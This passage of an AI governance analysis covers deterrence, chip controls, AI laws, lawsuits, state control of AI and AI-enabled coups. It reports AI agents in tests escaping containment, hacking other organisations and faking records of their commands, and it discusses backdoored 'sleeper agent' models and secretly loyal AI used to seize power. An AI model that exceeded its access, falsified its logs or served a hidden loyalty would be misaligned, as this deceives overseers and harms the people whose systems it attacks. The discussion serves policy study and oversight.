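If a state would gain ten times as much from success as it would lose from failure, sabotage has to succeed more than 91% of the time to deter it. If an attack brings only a few months' delay, the loss is small and the required probability is higher still. Deterrence by sabotage therefore works best on governments that doubt the value of superintelligence or fear it. It could support a halt that most states already want, but it is unlikely to replace one.

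### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks when they are frightened enough. As Baker and colleagues note, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped an enemy choose targets. START, the 1991 treaty discussed earlier, provided for continuous monitoring at the entrances of certain facilities, and the guarded data centre is modelled on this arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent for separating inspectors from enforcers, since it checks compliance but refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the United Nations Security Council.

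But the materials are very different. Uranium is radioactive and has few civilian uses, whereas an AI chip has no distinctive physical signature and may be used for ordinary services such as answering customers' questions. A bomb requires a physical minimum of fissile material, but the computation needed for a given AI capability shrinks every year. Stolen model weights can also be copied any number of times, unlike a stolen warhead.

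Inspecting an AI training run would reveal more than counting missiles, which doesn't show how to build them, because inspectors would have to handle the code and data that make the model valuable. An AI agreement would also have to catch nearly every violation if one hidden project could give its owner a decisive advantage, whereas a few hidden warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two countries that each had thousands. The methods for verifying an AI agreement are decades less mature than those for nuclear arms control.

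### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to any limits. A meeting in Beijing in May 2026 ended without a signed agreement, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, the two governments held their first AI dialogue while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

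Trump's summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, later that month brought modest results. The governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another meeting by November, and to create a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", its preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

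The incident channel could be useful even without a halt. If runaway agents like those in the Hugging Face attack broke into a Chinese power company, American officials could explain that their government had not ordered the break-in. Under a halt, the two governments would need the same kind of contact whenever inspectors found something ambiguous. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Both measures fit the first stage of the rollout that Scher and colleagues propose.

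Less than two months later, the US Commerce Department closed a gap in its chip controls that had let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad when they could not import them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such companies above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

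"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes), or about 750 H100s, counted across linked data centres. A Chinese company with computing power just under this threshold could still perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. The rule makes frontier training harder for Chinese companies, but it is much looser than the limits in the draft treaty.

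A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The threat came days before another summit between Trump and Xi, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). The US Treasury was involved in both policies. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, had worked on the incident channel before the September summit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the chip rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

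### Whether chip controls help or hurt a deal

Chip controls make some parts of verification easier. Scher and Thiergart point out that keeping AI chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must join an agreement. The November rule also gives data centres a strong reason to find out who is using their chips, which inspectors would also need to know. The United States can offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese participation. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how a buyer uses exported chips, precise rules could replace bans on whole countries and American companies could sell more.

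However, the controls give China reasons to avoid the foreign supply chain that makes chips easy to track. China is trying to reproduce each step of that chain, though progress is slow. If it succeeds, foreign companies will no longer know how many chips China has, and inspectors will depend on access to Chinese factories. Smuggling is a related problem because owners of illegally imported chips would incriminate themselves by registering them, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty. American leverage also has limits, as Beijing showed in 2025 when it told companies not to buy a chip that Washington had agreed to license.

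Chip controls probably help to enforce a halt against third countries, but they help to bring China into one only if the United States is willing to trade them away. There was little sign of that in autumn 2026. American officials tightened the controls soon after a summit, and public descriptions of the rule include no offer of relief for China in exchange for inspections. The United States could test whether such a trade is possible at little risk by licensing chips for a single data centre with Chinese customers, on condition that inspectors from both countries monitor it. If the inspections failed, neither country's security would have depended on them, and each government would learn how the other tries to get around the checks.

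## Steering AI development by law without halting it

A government doesn't need a treaty to regulate the companies that build or sell AI in its territory, and several governments now have laws that steer development without capping it. These laws, and the accords and lawsuits that accompany them, can let a government learn what companies are building, set conditions on it, punish harm, and stop a model.

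| Instrument | Learn | Set conditions | Punish | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Demand documents, test models | Providers must reduce serious risks | Fines | Withdraw a model from the EU market |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Published safety plans, incident reports | Developers must follow their own plans | Fines | No |
| White House Accord | Auditors whom the companies hire | Voluntary controls | No | No |
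| Paris Call | Shared alerts about incidents | Voluntary outside testing | No | No |
| Courts | Subpoenas, disclosure of evidence | Orders to change practices | Penalties, loss of profits | Injunctions |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act gives regulators the widest powers of any of these laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It cannot stop a training run in California, but a company that lost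 its European customers would have less money for training.

The Commission's first cases may concern the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests so far and was assessing the replies.

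The companies have a plausible defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach for this reason. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act partly supports this view, because it requires providers of the largest models to address risks from development as well as from sale and use. But a company becomes a provider by putting a model on the market, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model. The Commission's case would be stronger for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already offering that model in Europe.

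### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework, which is a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer for failing to follow its framework or misleading the public about it. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they may not punish employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act builds on California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers can already register under it.

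| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Yearly revenue | Any | Above $500 million for the main duties | Above $500 million for the main duties |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
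| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits address a weakness in California's approach, under which the state mostly has to take a company's word that it is following its plan.

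A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, 300 times the Californian maximum for one violation. The compute thresholds leave gaps. DeepSeek-V3's training run was below all of them, and the gaps will widen as algorithms improve. In Europe, the Commission can partly close the gap by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

### Voluntary agreements

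The American federal government has relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord provides for four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

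The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must now form an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering giving the framework legal force, which would make it more like the Illinois law.

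International commitments are even looser. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports. His request is not binding, and a framework without the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would leave out most frontier development.

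### Lawsuits against the developers

Courts can act under laws that legislatures wrote long before frontier AI existed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers harm to the health, comfort or property of a whole community. He argues that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and deceived the public by promising that the tests were secure.

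The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the Hugging Face attack as foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California served a subpoena in September, and the complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since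 the attack.

Four days earlier, four nonprofits had asked for much more in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX: they want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the nonprofits call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing general or superhuman AI, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack others' computers or can escape their developers' control. Much of the evidence comes from warnings by the companies' own leaders, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". By mid-November no court had ruled on the case.

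The nonprofits have a harder task than California. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must show that they lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about staff time in 2023, so they may be able to meet this requirement. A larger obstacle is that no statute forbids recursive self-improvement, and California's legislature chose in SB 53 to regulate frontier development without banning it. A judge might order companies to contain agents that hack other people's computers, which the law already treats as a wrong, but would need much more confidence to ban a whole field of research. The order would also have to define what it banned, since Claude already writes most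 of Anthropic's code.

If the nonprofits won everything they asked for, five American companies would face a halt with no agreed conditions for ending it. Chinese developers could continue and would probably soon catch up.

Other states have asked courts to restrict OpenAI's development of new models without halting it. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October to bar it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida filed its request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused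 the pause, because OpenAI was also under pressure from the summer's incidents.

Courts can also make it harder for companies to slow AI development. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at their subscribers' expense. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and a joint slowdown can look like such an agreement. A company has a much better defence if a statute requires it to slow down, so developers who want a coordinated slowdown have another reason to ask for legislation.

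### The July break-in, law by law

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful case for judging these laws and agreements because it happened inside a company, during a test. The table treats each of them as if it had been in full effect that July.

| | Required before the attack | Revealed during it | Punished after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, safeguards and security, unless the research exemption applied | Nothing until OpenAI knew, then a report "without undue delay" | Failure to reduce the risk or report it |
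| California SB 53 | A published plan for risks from internal use | Nothing until OpenAI knew, then a report within 15 days if the attack qualified | Breach of the plan, false statements or a missing report |
| New York RAISE Act | A similar plan | As in California, but within 72 hours | Similar breaches |
| Illinois SB 315 | A similar plan and a yearly audit | Nothing from the audit, unless one was under way | Breaches of the state's duties |
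| White House Accord | An internal safety team and an outside auditor | Whatever the team noticed | Nothing |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" | An alert to other signatories | Nothing |
| Nuisance and unfair competition law | No specific precautions | Nothing | Unsafe practices and deceptive promises |

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to ask permission for the test, keep the agents' machines separate, have a person watch the agents, or leave the normal safeguards against hacking switched on. SB 53 did require a plan for risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But a plan can meet that requirement without covering a shared space where agents can leave one another messages. An Illinois auditor might have found that space if the audit covered research systems as well as documents.

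The attack would also have ended before any report was due. According to California's complaint, it lasted about two and a half days, while New York allows 72 hours for a report and California allows 15 days. The AI Act's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. All of these periods start only once the company knows of the incident, and OpenAI says it learned of this one from Hugging Face, days after it happened. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report later, which gives developers an incentive to monitor poorly. A duty to monitor agents continuously would help more than a shorter deadline.

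SB 53 may not even have required a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to escape control or monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The best argument for a duty to report is that some agents faked records of their commands. OpenAI could answer that these were small experiments that did not raise the risk of catastrophe. The attack might therefore fall outside a law written for failures of control. The legislature could fix this by adding to the definition any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, whatever the damage.

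Punishment is the only part of the test that has begun in reality, and it relies mostly on older law. California brought its case under general statutes, but one of them, the Unfair Competition Law, lets the state use breaches of other laws as evidence of an unlawful practice. That law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Ordinary hacking laws fit the case badly because they usually require that a person meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

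### Licensing before training

Under every law described so far, a developer may go ahead unless a regulator or judge intervenes. Under licensing, it would need permission first. A company that wanted to train a model above a certain size would have to describe the planned run, the abilities it expected, its security and its methods of containment. The regulator could refuse, or grant a licence with conditions, such as a pause for tests at fixed points during training. The company might need another licence before using the finished model internally and a third before selling it, much as American nuclear plants traditionally needed one permit for construction and another for operation. In 2023, Altman recommended to the US Senate that an agency license the most capable models.

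A milder version resembles the American rule for testing new drugs on people. The developer would notify the regulator and could start after 30 days unless the regulator objected. This would give officials a chance to stop a dangerous run without requiring them to approve every run.

One argument for licensing is that the threat of a lawsuit deters enormous disasters less well than small ones, because a company can't pay for damage greater than everything it owns. Insurance doesn't solve this problem. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for its share sale, in which the company warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Licensing can also cover the testing stage. The July agents escaped during testing, before any customer had used most of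 them. A regulator could have required OpenAI to prove that its test environment was isolated before running tens of thousands of agents in it.

But the regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Its abilities would be hard to predict, so much of an application would be guesswork. Officials might also have overlooked the shared space that OpenAI did. They would rely on experts who have worked for the companies or hope to. A government could use the power to refuse permission against its critics or in favour of its friends. Waiting for permission would also delay useful models along with dangerous ones.

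Whether licensing steers AI development or halts it depends largely on the standard applicants have to meet. Nobody can yet prove that a much more capable model would be safe, so a law requiring such proof would force the regulator to refuse every application for one. If the law asked only for evidence of good security, careful testing and a plan for emergencies, well-run companies would pass. Legislators would need to decide which standard they wanted, because a vague word such as "safe" would leave the choice to the regulator.

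### Too weak, or too great a burden

Critics who fear catastrophe think steering changes very little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the White House Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The state laws are open to a similar complaint. They punish companies for breaking their own plans, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. A $1 million fine is also trivial compared with the value of developing the next model before a rival does.

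Defenders can reply that disclosure makes stronger action possible. Bonta's deception claim depends on OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards, and laws that require such statements give prosecutors more to check. Published plans also let outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens its commitments. This reply is convincing only if companies answer regulators' questions. California's dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas suggests that a duty to disclose needs penalties large enough to deter refusal. The AI Act comes closest to providing them, since the Commission can fine a provider for withholding information or refusing access to a model.

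Critics on the other side say that rules protect the largest companies and slow useful work. The costs of safety staff, lawyers and auditors are largely fixed. Compliance costs of $5 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Three similar state laws with different deadlines add work without necessarily adding safety. The Trump administration has so far avoided large-scale regulation partly because it fears losing ground to China.

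The thresholds partly address this objection. In California and New York, the main duties don't apply to a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model, or to a frontier developer with revenue under $500 million. The AI Act has no revenue exemption, but few small companies can afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Delay is also a weak objection to laws that require a company to publish a plan and report accidents, because neither duty stops a training run. It is a much stronger objection to licensing and to the order that the nonprofits want.

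Both criticisms can be true of the same law, because a long safety plan that nobody checks costs money without preventing anything. A single national law with a few specific duties would probably address both criticisms better than three state laws do. It could require developers to isolate and continuously monitor dangerous tests, report any break-in within days, and admit inspectors who have no financial ties to the company. Those duties would have applied to the July tests, and they would cost little for a developer that never runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

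## State command of AI and the concentration of power

The laws and agreements described so far let companies decide what to build, within limits. A government could instead own, run or direct AI development. Supporters of state command want elected officials, not a few executives, to make the biggest decisions about AI. Critics fear that the people who already command the army and police would also control the most capable models.

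### Forms of state command

| Form | What the government controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with conditions | What a supplier delivers, and on what terms | The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million |
| Compulsory order | Particular acts, such as supplying a product | A 2023 American order to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, revoked in 2025 |
| Part ownership | Whatever rights come with the shares | The US government's stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel |
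| Nationalisation | A whole company, with its chips and models | British coal mining in 1947 |
| One national project | All frontier development in a country | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs |
| One international project | All frontier development in the member countries | The Baruch Plan of 1946 for an international atomic authority, which never took effect |

A government contract barely counts as command while the company can refuse it and sell elsewhere. It lets the government set conditions on its purchases without a new law. But officials can agree to terms that no legislature has debated, and the conditions don't apply to what the company sells to other customers.

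The main American statute for compelling companies to supply the government is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make them put government orders first. During a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, such an order could get the best model to defenders within days. A president might also try to use the Act to make a company remove a safety limit.

Part ownership gives the public a share of the profits, and sometimes a say in decisions. The rights attached to the shares matter more than the size of the stake. The US government's stake in Intel came without a board seat, whereas a single "golden share" in the steelmaker US Steel lets the president veto certain plant closures or moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI company could carry a veto over large training runs. However, a government that profits from a company's growth has a reason to regulate it gently.

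Nationalisation would put the training and release of AI models under officials whom voters can remove, and would end the pressure to please investors. In the United States it would probably take an act of Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had acted without authority when he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Researchers might also resign, leaving the state with chips and models but few people who could improve them.

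A single national project would end the race between AI developers within a country. Its managers could stop for safety tests without losing customers to a domestic rival, and one organisation is easier to guard against spies than several. But other governments might see the project as a weapons programme and speed up their own AI work. A single international project could also end the race among its member countries, provided that none of them ran a secret project. It would, however, leave no comparable organisation to expose its mistakes or resist its leaders.

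Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, is sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI and worries about putting all development into one international institution. In an interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, she preferred a model based on Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Under this model, an international body would make the rules and contract with several competing developers.

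State projects are not automatically more accountable than private ones. As vice president, Truman knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project. AI companies have to answer subpoenas, and their employees sometimes talk to journalists. A classified project could avoid most of this scrutiny, so its accountability would depend on whether legislators and judges had the clearance and expertise to inspect it.

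### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the US government and Anthropic in early 2026 began over a contract, but the government soon threatened a compulsory order. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

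In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might become critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to help make them more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

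The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, argued that a supplier should not be able to overrule the military. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

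Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the label and barred military contractors from any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. According to Amodei, no American company had received the label before. When the formal letter arrived on 4 March, Anthropic read it as much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts (Amodei 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

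Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. The courts reached opposite results, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Struck down one designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |
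| Government's motive | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | To avoid a supplier that refused an essential contract term |
| Danger from Claude | No greater than from any other AI model | Restrictions might stop it from working during an operation |
| Procedure | The company should have had a hearing first | The company had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

The judges also read the evidence differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority stressed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed using Claude in a military operation abroad. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, found that the limits on military use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see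 how the Pentagon used the model. The refusals the government kept citing occurred at a health agency using the commercial version.

These findings can be partly reconciled. Anthropic can't switch off a military copy of Claude, but training also shapes what a model will do, and nobody can predict this perfectly. The government's worry about reliability was therefore reasonable, but it applies to every supplier's models, so it is a poor explanation for a penalty on one company. Government lawyers conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

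The label from the Washington case still stood in November. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records point to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

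### Who should limit a state's use of AI

Both sides agreed that the Pentagon may buy from someone else. Amodei called this the department's prerogative, and Lin said the same in her ruling. The lawsuits therefore concern how far a government may punish a supplier that refuses. They will not settle who should decide whether a government may use AI for mass surveillance when another supplier is willing to supply it.

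The case against letting companies decide is strong. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and a commander needs to know before a battle whether the software will work. Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. A company with worse motives than Anthropic could use the same control to obstruct a war it disliked or to favour a foreign customer.

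Still, a supplier's refusal has some value as a check, especially when a technology has changed faster than the law. Anthropic also knew more than the Pentagon about how its models fail. But the check lasts only until a competitor accepts the terms the supplier refused. In a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might in good faith be relying on Pentagon guidelines to rule out some uses of autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon can change those guidelines.

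The executive can remove limits it sets for itself when they become inconvenient. The court majority in Washington left the president and the secretary of war to balance the risks, which suggests that judges will not impose limits that Congress hasn't written. A statute would bind every supplier and every later secretary, and elected representatives would have debated it. Some members of Congress have started on one. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in charge of lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in the Senate's efforts. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust limits into the bill, in *Congress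 Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

Congress is therefore the best body to set the limits, with courts to enforce them. But it is slow, and the president can veto what it passes. Until Congress acts, companies should be free to refuse a use they consider dangerous. The government should be free to buy elsewhere, but not to ruin a company for refusing.

### How AI could help someone seize power

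As Ball noted, rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Commanders did not carry out orders to drag out its members, many soldiers held back, and within hours 190 members voted to end martial law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine what happens if AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials.

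Suppose that a plot needs 500 people and that each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the plot succeeds less than 1% of the time. If AI does most of the work and only ten people have to cooperate, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Real conspirators influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but a plot that needs fewer people has fewer who might stop it.

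Replacing soldiers with AI doesn't help a coup plotter if the AI refuses too. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to obey or refuse together. An army of AI systems that reliably refused unconstitutional orders would be a better safeguard than an army of frightened conscripts. But if the systems obeyed only the president, there might be no refusals. A head of state could demand such loyalty openly and present it as ordinary military discipline.

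A model's loyalty can also be secret. Someone who controls training could teach a model to behave normally until a signal or opportunity appears, and then to serve one person. If government offices and armed forces used that model, the plotter would have agents throughout the state before anyone noticed. If AI systems do the research that produces their successors, a secretly loyal model could also train later models to have the same loyalty.

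Researchers have already built a simple version of a secret loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A secretly loyal agent would have to do much more than react to a date, such as judge when to act and hide its purpose under questioning. The experiment therefore shows that hidden behaviour can persist, but not that a useful secret loyalty is practical yet.

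A small group could also gain power through sole access to the best models. With enough chips, it could run millions of copies to find weaknesses in government networks, design weapons or plan a campaign against its opponents. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, often without the restrictions customers face, as in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. If AI research were fully automated, a lead of a few months could become a very large difference in ability.

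*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) lists three routes to power: a coup through the existing military, a private group that builds its own armed force, and an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances. Heads of state and company leaders would start from different positions.

| | Head of state | Company leader |
|---|---|---|
| Starting advantage | Lawful command of the army, police and civil service | Control over training and early use of new models |
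| Likely route | Replace people with openly loyal AI, then ignore courts or cancel elections | Sell secretly loyal AI to the government, or build a private force |
| What is missing | Control over the best models | Legal authority and weapons |
| Best time to stop it | Before AI takes over soldiers' and officials' jobs | Before the government adopts the model |

Nationalising AI development or running a single national project would reduce the danger from company leaders, but it would put the army and the best AI under the head of state. Leaving AI development to a few companies would avoid this but preserve the danger from their leaders. A head of state and a company leader could also work together, in which case neither would need secretly loyal AI or a private army.

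Dismantling checks and balances needs the least new technology of the three routes, because purging a tax office or monitoring journalists requires mostly software. A military coup without soldiers requires large numbers of reliable autonomous weapons, and Anthropic argued in February that these do not exist. Hadshar also describes how power could become concentrated without any coup. In this scenario, elections continue, but biased AI systems help party insiders choose the candidates, and a few rich people decide foreign policy and investment.

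Hadshar thinks the best objection to her view is that almost everyone, including most of today's elites, would lose from extreme concentration of power, and so would have every reason to join forces against it. She answers that events may move too fast for institutions designed to work at human speed, that people may not recognise what is happening, and that AI could make many elites rich enough to accept it. She would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stayed at its current level. Her estimate of the danger therefore depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work, which is plausible but not certain.

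Someone plotting an AI-enabled coup has a selfish reason to hesitate, because the coup could leave neither the plotter nor any other human in charge. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter pointed out that such a coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI to take over. The plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use people to keep those systems under control.

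### Whether a halt needs a powerful enforcer

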